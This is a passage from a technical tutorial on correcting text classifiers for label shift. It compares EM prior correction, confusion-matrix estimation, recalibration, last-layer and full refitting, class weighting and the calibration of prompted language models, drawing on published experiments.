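Recalibration takes EM from clearly worse than the confusion matrix method to clearly better, but makes little difference to the confusion matrix method itself. However, with 100 classes, a mild shift and 10,000 examples, the confusion matrix method did slightly better than EM with BCTS (0.073 against 0.088).

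Log loss is a better guide than expected calibration error (ECE) for choosing between recalibration methods. ECE, as Alexandari and colleagues calculate it, uses only the probability of the predicted class, so it can miss errors in the probabilities of the other classes. With 500 validation scans, a method that scaled each class separately but had no offsets had a slightly lower ECE than BCTS but a higher log loss. On the target with 90% healthy scans, it raised accuracy by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for BCTS.

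### How EM and the confusion matrix are related

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, show that the two approaches are versions of one procedure. First, replace each text with a summary, z. Under label shift, the distribution of z within each class stays the same, so the target distribution of z must be a weighted mixture of the source ones:

q(z) = Σ w(y) p(z, y)

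The next step is to find the weights w that make the two sides match. The confusion matrix method uses the predicted label as z and solves linear equations for the weights. EM with a calibrated classifier uses the full list of posteriors as z and finds the weights that maximise the likelihood.

The methods therefore differ in both the summary they use and how they match it. To find out which difference matters, Garg and colleagues built a hybrid that replaces each text's posteriors with the class frequencies that the confusion matrix gives for its predicted label, then maximises the likelihood as usual. These posteriors are calibrated by construction, but they are coarse because every text with the same predicted label gets the same ones.

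On artificial data and two image collections, the hybrid performed about as well as the ordinary confusion matrix method. EM with BCTS beat both, with a squared error 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift. The hybrid also maximises the likelihood, so the advantage of EM must come from the richer summary. Garg and colleagues ran a further test on artificial data for which they knew the correct posteriors. They grouped these posteriors into bins and replaced each one with its bin's average, and the error fell as the number of bins rose.

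The confusion matrix method loses information when it discards the differences between texts with the same label. EM keeps those differences but is exposed to a different loss. Garg and colleagues bound its error by a sum of two terms:

error ≤ (1/σ) × [ sampling error + C × calibration error ]

In this simplified form, C is a constant and σ measures how well the posteriors separate the classes. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of target texts. The calibration error does not shrink with more target texts, so a company with millions of unlabelled reviews and a badly calibrated classifier would get a precise but wrong estimate of the class proportions. Only labelled validation data can reduce the calibration error.

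The posteriors must be calibrated jointly across all classes. For example, among texts with posteriors of 50%, 30% and 20% for three classes, the classes must occur in those proportions. Garg and colleagues show that checking each class separately does not guarantee a correct estimate.

Like the confusion matrix method, EM fails if the classifier cannot tell two classes apart. Garg and colleagues prove that, for a calibrated classifier, both methods have a unique answer under the same condition, which is that the soft confusion matrix has an inverse. In the bank's case, if messages about lost cards and stolen cards got the same posteriors, EM would be no better than the confusion matrix method at estimating the proportion of each.

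Dividing the work between two classifiers can reduce the dependence on calibration. In *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift*, Jeong, An and colleagues (2026) do this for streams of unlabelled data. They use a separate calibrated classifier only to estimate the proportions, then apply the result to the main classifier. LEIP, a method from April 2026, instead updates the estimated prior after each item and uses it to adjust the next posterior. This requires a weaker form of calibration than EM does. LEIP was tested on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, so those tests don't show how well it works on text.

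### Recalibrating for the target without target labels

BCTS calibrates a classifier for the source. After a shift, a company may also want to know how well calibrated the classifier is on the target, where there are no labels. Popordanoska and colleagues estimate the calibration error on the target by reweighting labelled source texts.

Suppose the company has 1,000 labelled source reviews and 1,000 unlabelled target reviews. The classifier gives 50 source reviews about an 80% probability of being positive, and 40 of them are. If half the target reviews are positive, the class weights are 0.56 for positive reviews and 5 for negative ones. Among target reviews given that same probability, the company should expect about 40 × 0.56 = 22 positive and 10 × 5 = 50 negative. Only 31% of these would be positive, so the classifier overstates the probability of a positive review by 49 percentage points.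 The general formula repeats this calculation for every level of probability, but divides by the actual number of target reviews at each level instead of the expected number.

The estimate depends on the class weights, which the company must get from EM or a confusion matrix. Popordanoska and colleagues compared four sources of weights on 100 classes of images, with some classes much rarer than others in the source data and all equally common in the target data. The regularised confusion matrix method gave the most accurate estimates of calibration error, ahead of EM with BCTS. Garg and colleagues used equally common source classes throughout, so their strong results for EM may not carry over to skewed training data.

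A 2024 method called *LaSCal* uses the estimator to adjust the classifier's probabilities so that the estimated calibration error on the target is as small as possible, without any target labels. The adjustment doesn't change the predicted labels. This is convenient for a team that has already approved them, but it means that LaSCal cannot recover the accuracy lost to a shift. In the example, the reviews with a probability of 80% would still count as positive, although most are negative. EM with the reweighting formula changes both the probabilities and the labels.

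One test of this approach is sentiment classification on Amazon reviews, with different users in the source and the target. New users may differ in how they express a given opinion and in how often they are satisfied. This makes the test more realistic than drawing reviews at random within each class, but a poor result could come from differences in how users write rather than from a flaw in the method.

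### Tweets with three sentiment classes

Most of the evidence for EM so far comes from images. Two large studies tested it on text and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

Moreo and Sebastiani used 11 collections of tweets labelled positive, neutral or negative. For each, they trained classifiers by logistic regression and drew 5,775 test samples of 100 tweets, covering every mix of the three classes in steps of 5 percentage points. The absolute error is the average gap between the estimated and true share of a class, so an error of 0.066 means 6.6 percentage points. The ranks compare eight methods by absolute error. An earlier study had tested the same eight on the original test sets, one per collection.

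| Method | Absolute error | Relative error | Average rank, new samples | Average rank, original test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting predicted labels | 0.110 | 3.38 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Averaging the posteriors | 0.132 | 3.75 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| Adjusted counting | 0.080 | 1.26 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Adjusted counting, soft version | 0.065 | 1.19 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| EM prior correction | 0.066 | 0.52 | 1.6 | 5.5 |

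Even plain counting did much better than always returning the training proportions, which would have given an absolute error of 0.235 on these samples of tweets. EM and soft adjusted counting did equally well on absolute error. On relative error, which gives more weight to small classes, EM did much better and had the best result on 10 of the 11 collections.

The ranks changed so much because the original test sets contained little shift, an average of only 3 points per class. Averaging the posteriors pulls the estimate towards the training proportions, which helps when those are nearly right. EM does not do this, so in a collection that has barely shifted, its noise can add more error than its correction removes. Saerens and colleagues had warned that EM might make estimates worse when there was no shift.

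EM was clearly worse than soft adjusted counting on SemEval 2013 (0.097 against 0.078) and SemEval 2014 (0.076 against 0.054), and slightly worse on SemEval 2015. All three collections have the same training tweets, so their results are closer to one piece of evidence against EM than to three.

### News stories with up to 37 topics

Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2020), in *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, tested whether EM also improves the posteriors and how the results change as the number of classes grows. They used 517,978 Reuters news stories, each labelled with one of 37 topics. In each run they drew 1,000 stories for training and 1,000 for testing, with class proportions chosen at random separately for each set.

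The two-class runs separated one topic from all the rest, 500 times for each topic. The others used 5, 10, 20 or all 37 topics, with 500 runs for each number of topics. The researchers trained four kinds of classifier: support vector machines, logistic regression, naive Bayes and random forests. They tested support vector machines only with Platt scaling, and the other three both with and without it. There were 143,500 runs in all.

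The Brier score measures the error in the posteriors as the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the truth. The table shows how EM changed the errors of the calibrated classifiers, averaged over the four kinds. For class shares, it compares EM with counting predicted labels.

| Classes | Error in class shares | Brier score | Average passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% lower | 28% lower | 17 |
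| 5 | 13% higher | 6% lower | 36 |
| 10 | 50% higher | 28% higher | 113 |
| 20 | 133% higher | 57% higher | 267 |
| 37 | 251% higher | 72% higher | 415 |

Without calibration, EM raised the error in the estimated class shares by 73% even with two classes. With 37 classes and uncalibrated logistic regression, EM had not converged after 1,000 iterations in 99.8% of runs, compared with 4% after calibration.

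EM tended to give most topics a share of zero and divide nearly all of the total among a few. Esuli and colleagues measured this with an evenness score (entropy), which is 1 when all classes are equally common and 0 when one class has every text. With 37 topics, the score averaged 0.94 for the true proportions and 0.40 for the EM estimates.

The collapse happens because a fall in a topic's estimated share lowers that topic's posterior for every story on the next pass, and the average of those posteriors becomes the new, lower estimate. With calibrated posteriors, the fall stops near the right share because some stories are so clearly about the topic that their posteriors stay high. If the posteriors are too cautious, no story's posterior stays high enough to stop the fall, and the share can keep falling to zero, as in the example with a stated confidence of 70%.

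The direction of the errors in class shares is more reliable than their size. With 37 topics, the reported average error after EM was 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1. This conflicts with the reported fall in evenness from 0.94 to about 0.40, which requires an average error of at least about 0.35. If the evenness scores are correct, EM did even more harm with many topics than the table indicates. The Brier scores, which were measured separately, show the same trend.

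Esuli and colleagues also found that EM helped more, or hurt less, as the shift grew. They recommend it only when the classifier is calibrated, the shift is substantial and there are about five classes at most.

### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies' results do not really conflict over the number of classes, because three sentiment classes fall between the two-class runs, where EM clearly helped, and the five-class runs, where the results were mixed. Both studies also found EM most useful under large shifts.

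Tuning probably helps explain why the findings on calibration seem to conflict. Moreo and Sebastiani got good results from logistic regression without a separate calibration step, but they tuned its regularisation, which controls how closely the model can fit its training data. For each collection, they tried ten strengths on validation samples with simulated shifts and kept the one that gave the best estimates of the class shares. Stronger regularisation makes posteriors more cautious, so this tuning probably had much of the same effect as calibration. Esuli and colleagues left regularisation at its default strength.

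The amount of labelled data differed even more. Every class in the tweet collections had at least about 300 labelled examples. The news classifiers had 1,000 stories for both training and calibration, an average of 27 per topic when there were 37 topics. Because the proportions were random, about half of the 37-topic training sets would have had at least one topic with an expected count of less than one story. Such a topic has a very large weight and nearly violates the requirement that every target class occur in the source.

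The calibration method may have added to the problem. Esuli and colleagues applied Platt scaling to each topic separately, whereas BCTS fits all the classes together. Posteriors can be calibrated for each topic without being calibrated jointly, and Garg and colleagues found this weaker kind of calibration insufficient.

The image experiments by Alexandari and colleagues support this reading. EM with BCTS gave good estimates for 100 classes, far more than the 37 topics, but it had 7,000 to 10,000 validation images for recalibration, or 70 to 100 per class. EM can therefore work with many classes, but a large number becomes a problem when there are too few labelled examples per class to calibrate the posteriors. That explanation fits all three studies, but the 100-class experiments used at least 70 validation images per class, so they did not test it with data as scarce as in the news study.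 Images may also be easier to calibrate than news stories.

For a company with two or three sentiment classes and a few hundred labelled reviews of each, EM with BCTS is a good first choice. The bank, with dozens of message types and few examples of some, should first test the method on its own validation messages. It can fit the calibration on one half and run EM on the other, keeping the class proportions the same. The estimate should stay near the source prior, and a share that falls to zero is a clear warning. The bank can then resample the second half to simulate larger shifts and compare EM with the regularised confusion matrix method. If it has too few labelled messages for this test, merging the rarest types before estimating their shares is safer than running EM on all the types separately.

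## Refitting a classifier with labelled examples

A company that labels some texts by hand can correct its classifier directly, but what it learns from the labels depends on where the texts come from.

Labelled texts with the source class proportions show how well calibrated the classifier is and how often it confuses the classes, but they contain no information about the new proportions. Suppose the company in the sentiment example sets aside 1,000 source reviews, 90% of them positive, and searches for the threshold that classifies them most accurately. The result will be close to −1.10, the threshold the classifier already has. With 100,000 source reviews it would be even closer to −1.10, although the best threshold for the new product is 0.

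A labelled sample from the target shows both the new class proportions and the classifier's calibration, provided the sample is random. If the bank labelled only messages that reached the complaints team after the outage, 91% of its sample would be complaints, although the true share is 40%. A sample with equal numbers from each class would not show the true share either.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes a similar point about prediction sets, which give several possible labels for an item and should include the right one with a chosen probability. Calibrating them on source data helps only if the team knows how source and target are related, for example by label shift. If anything might have changed, the team cannot tell from unlabelled texts whether the sets are reliable for each class, and has to label some of the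 target texts.

### What 200 target labels reveal

If half of the target reviews are positive, 200 labels estimate that share with a standard error of 3.5 points. The estimates from unlabelled text in the same example had these standard errors:

| Target reviews | Method | Also requires | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 labelled | Counting the labels | Nothing | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 unlabelled | EM prior correction | Calibrated posteriors | 2.1 points |
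| 1,000 unlabelled | Confusion matrix | Exact error rates | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 unlabelled | Confusion matrix | Error rates measured on 1,000 source reviews | 6.4 points |

With a well-calibrated classifier, about 360 unlabelled reviews are as informative about the share of a common class as the 200 labels, so labelling only to estimate that share is often a waste of effort. But the company can use the labels to check the EM estimate, because counting labels does not require the label shift assumption that the unlabelled methods rely on. If the two estimates differ by more than about 8 percentage points, chance is an unlikely explanation, and either the posteriors are wrong or the texts within the classes have changed.

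Labels are least useful for rare classes. If 1% of the bank's messages are fraud reports, a sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none. The estimated share of fraud reports would then be zero, and reweighting would rule out fraud for every message. Adding a small constant to each class's count prevents this.

### One threshold, or one offset per class

The smallest refit changes only the threshold of a two-class classifier. This corrects the predicted labels but leaves the probabilities wrong. However, it works with any score that ranks texts sensibly, even one that isn't a probability.

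Chen, Card and Jurafsky (2022), in *Modular Domain Adaptation*, tuned the thresholds of four sentiment word lists, which score a text by its positive and negative words. They used five collections of tweets and reviews, taking each in turn as the target. Tuning on 250 target labels raised each list's average accuracy by 2.6 to 7.2 points.

Adding an offset to each class's score also corrects the probabilities. With two classes, only the difference between the offsets matters, so there is still only one number to set. A team can calculate the offsets by counting the classes in its target sample and applying the reweighting formula. Or it can choose the offsets that minimise log loss on the target labels, which does not require the source prior.

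The choice matters if the classifier is badly calibrated. The table gives approximate average accuracy on new reviews after the company uses 200 labels from the balanced target. The overconfident classifier is the earlier one that doubles all its log-odds. The best possible accuracy is 84.1%.

| Use of the 200 labels | Calibrated classifier | Overconfident classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 72.1% |
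| Count the classes, then reweight | 84.1% | 80.7% |
| Fit an offset by log loss | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Search for the most accurate threshold | 83.5% | 83.5% |

When the classifier is calibrated, counting the examples in each class needs the fewest labels to estimate the correction to a given precision. Fitting an offset by log loss would need more than twice as many, but it still finds the right threshold here if the classifier is overconfident.

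Searching for the threshold uses the labels least efficiently, because only the few reviews with scores near the threshold affect the choice. For the calibrated classifier, counting the classes in about 20 reviews would work as well as searching for the threshold with 200. The search also overfits. The chosen threshold will be about 2 percentage points more accurate on the 200 reviews than on new ones, because the company chose it for its accuracy on those reviews.

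With many classes, the offsets for the rare ones overfit. An offset estimated by counting has a standard error of roughly one divided by the square root of the number of examples in its class. With ten examples, the standard error is 0.32, so the weight for that class could easily be a third too high or too low.

Chen and colleagues built a text classifier for this kind of refit, intended for researchers who download a finished model and cannot see its training data. The model's producer trains it on several domains, such as news about different political issues. For each domain, the producer fixes the offsets at the logarithms of that domain's class shares, so the rest of the model has to learn only how a text's wording changes the odds. The user then replaces the offsets with the log class shares of a new domain, without any further training.

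One of their tests sorted news articles about six political issues into 15 classes by how they framed the issue. Climate articles, for example, are more often framed around resources than crime. Estimating the class shares from 100 labelled articles on a new issue gave an average accuracy within 1% of that obtained with the true shares, and more labels added little.

The user also needs labels to measure accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest splitting the labelled sample in two, estimating the shares on one half and measuring accuracy on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. This uses every label for both purposes without testing any offsets on the texts used to estimate them. The user can then estimate the final offsets from the whole sample.

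### Adding a temperature, and the theory of two-stage recalibration

Correcting only the offsets does not fix a classifier's overconfidence. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) considers a classifier trained on data with different class proportions from the labelled calibration data and the test data. The paper notes that estimated probabilities are miscalibrated even without label shift, so correcting the offsets alone is not enough.

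A temperature adds one more parameter to fit, however many classes there are. In the sentiment example, the scale of the log-odds can be estimated from 200 balanced target reviews with a standard error of about 14%, which is easily precise enough to detect a classifier that doubles the log-odds. Bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) fits the same parameters, and if fitted on target labels it would also learn the new class proportions.

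A company with many source labels and few target labels can divide the work between them. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, prove for two classes that the best recalibration for the target is the best recalibration for the source followed by reweighting:

target probability = reweight( recalibrate( score ) )

The company can therefore learn the recalibration from source labels and use the target labels only to count the classes.

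For the recalibration step, Sun and colleagues sort the labelled texts by score and divide them into bins of equal size. Each text then gets the share of positive texts in its bin as its new probability. With more bins, each has fewer texts, so its share is noisier. With fewer bins, texts with quite different scores get the same probability. For B bins and n labelled texts, the expected squared error is at most of the order of

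B/n + 1/B²

The first term measures the noise, and the second measures the lost detail. Their sum is smallest when B grows in proportion to the cube root of n. The error then falls in proportion to n^(−2/3), so a company would need about 32 times as many labels to reduce the error to a tenth.

The two-stage method uses the target labels only to estimate the class shares, so their contribution to the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of target labels. Sun and colleagues note that methods using only unlabelled target texts, such as the confusion-matrix method, achieve the same rate. A labelled text may still be more informative than an unlabelled one, but the error doesn't fall any faster as more are added.

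A simulation tested the theory with two normally distributed classes and an underconfident classifier whose log-odds were a quarter of the correct size. The classes were equally common in the source, but one made up 10% of the target. The simulation used 1,000 source labels and 100 target labels.

| Correction | Squared error of the probabilities | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate on source labels only | 0.019 | 14 points |
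| Recalibrate on target labels only | 0.051 | 23 points |
| Reweight without recalibrating | 0.026 | 16 points |
| Recalibrate on source labels, then reweight | 0.0034 | 6 points |

Using only the target labels gave the worst result, even though only they had the right proportions. The cube-root rule gives just four or five bins for 100 labels. The highest-scoring bin would hold 20 to 25 texts, including nearly all of the ten or so positives, so clear positives and doubtful cases would get the same middling probability. A method with fewer parameters would probably do better. In this simulation, a single scale factor and offset would describe the correction exactly, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such methods learn faster when their assumed form is right.

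Their formal guarantee requires many more labels than the simulation. The company would need about 1,400 target labels for the guarantee to hold with 90% probability when the rarer class makes up 10% of the target data.

### Refitting the final layer

A neural text classifier first turns each text into a list of numbers, its features. The final layer then calculates a score for each class:

score(y) = w(y) · features + b(y)

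Here w(y) is a list of weights, one for each feature, and b(y) is the offset. Suppose these scores give correct posteriors on the source. Reweighting for the target only adds a constant to each class's score, which changes b(y) but not w(y). Refitting the whole final layer with unlimited target labels would therefore give the old weights and new offsets.

If refitting the final layer gives clearly higher accuracy on fresh target texts than refitting the offsets, something besides the class proportions must be wrong. The texts within the classes may have changed, or the original weights may have been poor. To tell these apart, the company can refit the final layer on held-out source texts and check whether accuracy on the source also improves.

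Comparing the two refitted classifiers takes a fair number of labels. If they disagree on 10% of reviews, testing them on 200 fresh reviews gives a standard error of about 2.2 points for the difference in accuracy, so a gain of 3 points could easily be chance.

Fitting the weights is also much harder than fitting offsets. The basic version of BERT has 768 features, so its final layer has about 1,500 parameters for two classes. With only 200 labelled texts, there are more features than texts, and the layer can almost always classify them all correctly, even if the labels are random. Perfect accuracy on those texts is therefore not evidence that the classifier will work on new ones.

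Suppose, pessimistically, that the 768 features are independent and equally noisy, and that the classes are as far apart as in the sentiment example. A final layer fitted from scratch to the difference between the class averages would be about 68% accurate with 200 balanced labels, 80% with 2,000 and 83% with 10,000. With 200 labels, the company would do better to keep the old classifier, which is 72.1% accurate. Features trained for a similar task require fewer labels, because a few directions carry most of the information about the class. Starting from the old weights and penalising changes to them also reduces the number needed.

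Chawla, Singh and Drori (2021), in *Quantifying and Alleviating Distribution Shifts in Foundation Models on Review Classification*, tested the language models BERT, T5 and Jurassic-1 on reviews. Accuracy fell by up to 10% when the sentiment or the time period changed, and by 20% to 40% when the reviews came from a different industry or product sector. They reported that refitting only the final layer of each trained model, using 100 to 300 samples from the new distribution, halved these drops. Earlier practice had used 10,000 samples.

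The abstract reports the halving for all the shifts together and omits how skewed the sentiment classes were, so it does not show how much of the loss from changed sentiment the refit recovered, or whether offsets would have done as well. In the sentiment example, the exact offset recovers 12 of the 21 lost points, so a single offset could roughly halve the loss from a pure change in proportions. The larger drops between product sectors are more likely to involve changes in wording, which leave more for a final-layer refit to correct.

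How much accuracy a classifier loses over time also depends on the data. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests on data that differ from the training data, trained BERT to predict star ratings for Amazon reviews and tested it on reviews from later years. Its accuracy on these averaged 76.0%, and it trailed a model trained on reviews from the later period by at most 1.1 points in any year.

More recent work suggests that the proportions of the refitting data explain much of the benefit. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, studied models that rely on misleading cues. In one of their datasets, online comments that mention race, gender or religion are more often toxic, so a classifier may treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. They split each class by whether the cue was present and measured accuracy on the group where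 the model did worst.

Earlier researchers had found that refitting the final layer on held-out data improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data had the same imbalance as the training data. Hill and colleagues tested this claim on two image datasets and two text datasets, using BERT for the text. They kept the amount of data constant and varied the size of the small groups from 5% to 100% of the large ones, in both the training and the held-out data. Refitting produced significant gains only when the groups were better balanced in the held-out data than in the training data. On the comments dataset, refitting gave almost the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole model on data with the same balance.

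Because these groups are smaller than classes, changing their balance changes the texts within each class, so the experiment doesn't test label shift. But it helps explain what refitting the final layer does. Much of what the new layer learns is the mix of texts in the data used to fit it. A company should therefore refit on a random sample from the target, or know exactly how its sample differs from one.

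Hill and colleagues also found that a class-balanced refit could repair models harmed by a poor choice of balancing method in the original training. But on sentence pairs labelled as contradiction, entailment or neutral, where the classes were already balanced, the original BERT model beat every refit.

### Refitting the whole model

Training every layer further on target texts can repair the features, for example when reviewers start using new words that the old model treats as neutral. It also leaves the most room for overfitting, since even BERT-base has about 110 million parameters. Teams usually limit overfitting by stopping training early, but they need additional labelled examples to decide when to stop.

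Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on other domains for the same task, then compared further training with offsets. The table shows average accuracy on a new domain.

| Task | No adaptation | Offsets from 250 labels | Offsets from the true class shares | Further training on 250 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing of news articles | 59.9% | 61.3% | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| Period of preprint abstracts | 58.4% | 59.9% | 60.0% | 61.5% |
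| Ratings of Amazon reviews | 77.2% | 77.2% | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| Sentiment of tweets and reviews | 78.9% | 81.9% | 81.9% | 83.1% |

Further training was the most accurate method on all four tasks, ahead of even offsets based on the true class shares. Under pure label shift with correct source posteriors, no method could beat those offsets on average. The 6-point advantage on news framing therefore suggests that wording differs between issues. On the other tasks the advantage was at most 1.5 points, and some of it may come from better calibration.

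On Amazon reviews, the gain from offsets based on 250 labels averaged zero across product categories, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so the offsets made the model worse in some categories.

Chen and colleagues found that further training worked far better on a model that had already learned the task in other domains than on a general-purpose one, even with 1,000 target labels. The figures for 250 labels would therefore not apply to a company without such a model.

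*Fine-Tuning without Distortion* reports that training every layer can also distort what a model learned in its original training and reduce accuracy on data unlike the new training set. A bank that retrains every layer of its router on the week after the outage might find it worse at handling ordinary messages later. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* finds that training only some of the layers can match or beat the usual approaches, and that the best choice of layers depends on the kind of shift. For corrupted images, training the first few layers works best. For label shift, the argument about offsets suggests training the last layers instead.

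### Retraining with class weights

A company that knows or has estimated the target class shares can also retrain on its source data, multiplying the loss on each example by its class weight, q(y)/p(y). Lipton and colleagues retrained their classifier this way.

The effect of weighting may not last in large neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the networks without added regularisation labelled similar shares of images as dogs whatever the class weights, and mostly agreed on individual images. In a separate test with ten classes and simulated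 label shift, weighting improved accuracy on the target data at first, but the benefit then wore off.

The reason is that a large network can fit every training example. Once it classifies an example correctly with log-odds of m, the loss is close to e^(−m), and multiplying by a weight w gives

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

Giving an example a weight of 5 has the same effect as lowering its log-odds by log 5, or about 1.6. This reduction matters when typical log-odds are around 2, but hardly at all when training has pushed them to 50. The boundary then depends on where the nearest examples of each class lie, not on their weights.

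The same reasoning explains why L2 regularisation preserved some of the weights' effect in the experiments, while dropout did not help. L2 regularisation penalises large parameters, which keeps the log-odds from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, puts no such limit on them. But Byrd and Lipton object that L2 regularisation makes the size of the correction depend on a setting unrelated to the class proportions. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later formally explained why the weights' effect fades. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights can still help a network generalise better when training stops after a finite number of steps.

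The effect of class weights on a text classifier depends on how long it is trained. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With extreme weights, the share of pairs it labelled as paraphrases took over 100 passes through the data to settle. Teams typically train BERT for three or four passes, so class weights do affect its predictions in ordinary practice. A company that uses them should measure the model's average prediction instead of assuming that it matches the intended class prior.

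Unlike weighting, removing examples from one class had a lasting effect on the predictions. Byrd and Lipton suggest removing examples instead of weighting when the training set is large enough to do without them.

### Putting the class prior into the loss

A prior-adjusted loss adds the log of each class's source share to its score during training:

loss = −log [ e^(score(y) + log p(y)) / Σ e^(score(k) + log p(k)) ]

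The sum runs over all classes k. The added terms account for how common each class is, so the scores don't have to. In deployment, the company leaves the terms out if the target classes are equally common, or adds log q(y) if it knows the target shares. Chen and colleagues' model uses the same idea, with separate shares for each domain.

According to *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025), earlier researchers showed that a loss of this kind leads to the lowest average error over the classes, given enough data and a flexible enough model. The paper adds that corrections made after training may not perform as well as methods that deal with imbalance throughout training.

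The guarantee offers little assurance when the training set is small. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that the derivation assumes the same p(x|y) in training and testing. A network trained on few examples of a rare class may produce tightly grouped features for those examples but widely scattered ones for new texts of the same class. The effect on the final layer is like a change in p(x|y), even if the texts themselves come from the same distribution. The paper's subtitle, "Heavy Fine-Tuning Hurts", is a warning against training too many parameters in this situation.

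Prior-adjusted losses probably lose their effect in the same way as class weights. When the network already classifies an example correctly with high confidence, adding log p(y) to the scores has nearly the same effect as multiplying the loss by a weight. The strength of the adjustment may therefore need tuning. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor, 2025) derives near-optimal settings for linear classifiers that can fit their training data perfectly, and finds that logit adjustment with these settings reduces the harm from imbalance. The analysis assumes normally distributed features, so the settings may not transfer directly to text.

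Adding an offset after training avoids the fading. The offset requires a source prior, which *Prior2Posterior* (2024) computes from the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the class counts, much as Alexandari and colleagues did.

Combining corrections can overshoot. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) trained image classifiers on 100 classes, where the most common class had 100 times as many examples as the rarest. It also added artificial images for the rare classes. Accuracy was 45.8% with class-balanced sampling, 47.2% with logit adjustment and 45.0% with both. Compared with logit adjustment alone, the combination raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4% but lowered it on the most common ones from 62.4% to 48.7%. Balanced sampling had already removed most of the skew in the prior, so logit adjustment corrected for it a second time.

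A team that expects its class proportions to keep changing should usually train without weights and adjust the offsets afterwards, because applying new offsets doesn't require retraining. Weighted training makes more sense if the classifier has learned a rare class poorly. The class-weighted loss in *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, for instance, raised precision for rare cell types by 3.1 points and recall by 5.4.

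## Label shift in prompted language models

The reweighting formula divides by the source prior, which a company normally gets by counting classes in its training data. A language model that classifies from a prompt has no such data. The company writes an instruction, perhaps adds a few labelled examples, and puts the new text at the end. It then takes the probability that the model gives each label name as the next word or words, and scales these to sum to 1:

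p(y|x) = P(name of y | prompt, x) / Σ P(name of k | prompt, x)

A prompted language model learned to continue text of every kind, so there are no training proportions to look up for classes such as complaints or positive reviews. Its predictions still lean towards some labels, much like those of a classifier trained on skewed data. The source data, against which label shift is measured, can only be an earlier set of texts on which someone checked the model, such as a bank's messages from before an outage.

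### Why prompted models favor some labels

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 favored labels that were common among the examples in the prompt or appeared near its end. Given three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, a small version of the model labelled nearly 90% of a balanced test set negative. Changing only the order of four examples could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The label mix in a prompt is therefore a poor substitute for a source prior. Counting the labels in the film-review prompt would give a prior of 75% positive, even though the model labelled most of the test reviews negative.

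Label names also affect predictions. On a set of encyclopedia topics that were all equally common, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to predict names more often if they were more frequent on the web.

For one sentiment prompt, most of the lost accuracy came from the threshold. The model gave too many reviews a high probability of being positive, but moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.68 would have made it 94% accurate. The model separated the classes well, and its main fault was an offset in its probabilities, which reweighting can correct.

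The subject matter of the texts can also bias a model toward one label. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) had GPT-J label strings of random words as "hate" or "neutral". With random English words, it favored neither label. With random words from a collection of tweets in which the two classes were nearly balanced, it gave "hate" a probability of 95%.

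Newer models vary in how much the examples in a prompt affect them. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested prompts with a single example on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Of these prompts, the ones whose example was labeled "entailment" gave predicted class shares closest to the true ones, though prompts with no example sometimes did as well or better. The example's label had no significant effect on Mistral. Phi-4 gave nearly every text in one dataset the same label.

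Some systems choose different examples for each text. *Learn to Select* (2025) picks examples that resemble the text and match its expected label distribution. This could make a fixed correction less suitable, because the lean from the examples may differ from text to text.

### Dividing by the output on an empty input

Zhao and colleagues measured the lean by replacing the text with a "content-free" input such as "N/A". They then divided by the result:

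corrected p(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) / p(y|"N/A")

With one two-example prompt, GPT-3 gave the input "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. The correction divides each label's probability for a review by that label's probability for "N/A". If GPT-3 gives a review a 60% probability of being positive, the results are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, the probability of positive is 48%, and the label changes to negative. In the experiments, which averaged over three inputs like "N/A", the correction raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points.

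Dividing a language model's label probabilities by its output for a content-free input is the reweighting formula with that output as the source prior and equal target proportions. This can remove the model's bias toward particular labels, but it does not detect label shift. A company whose reviews are 90% positive would still need to know its class proportions and multiply by them.

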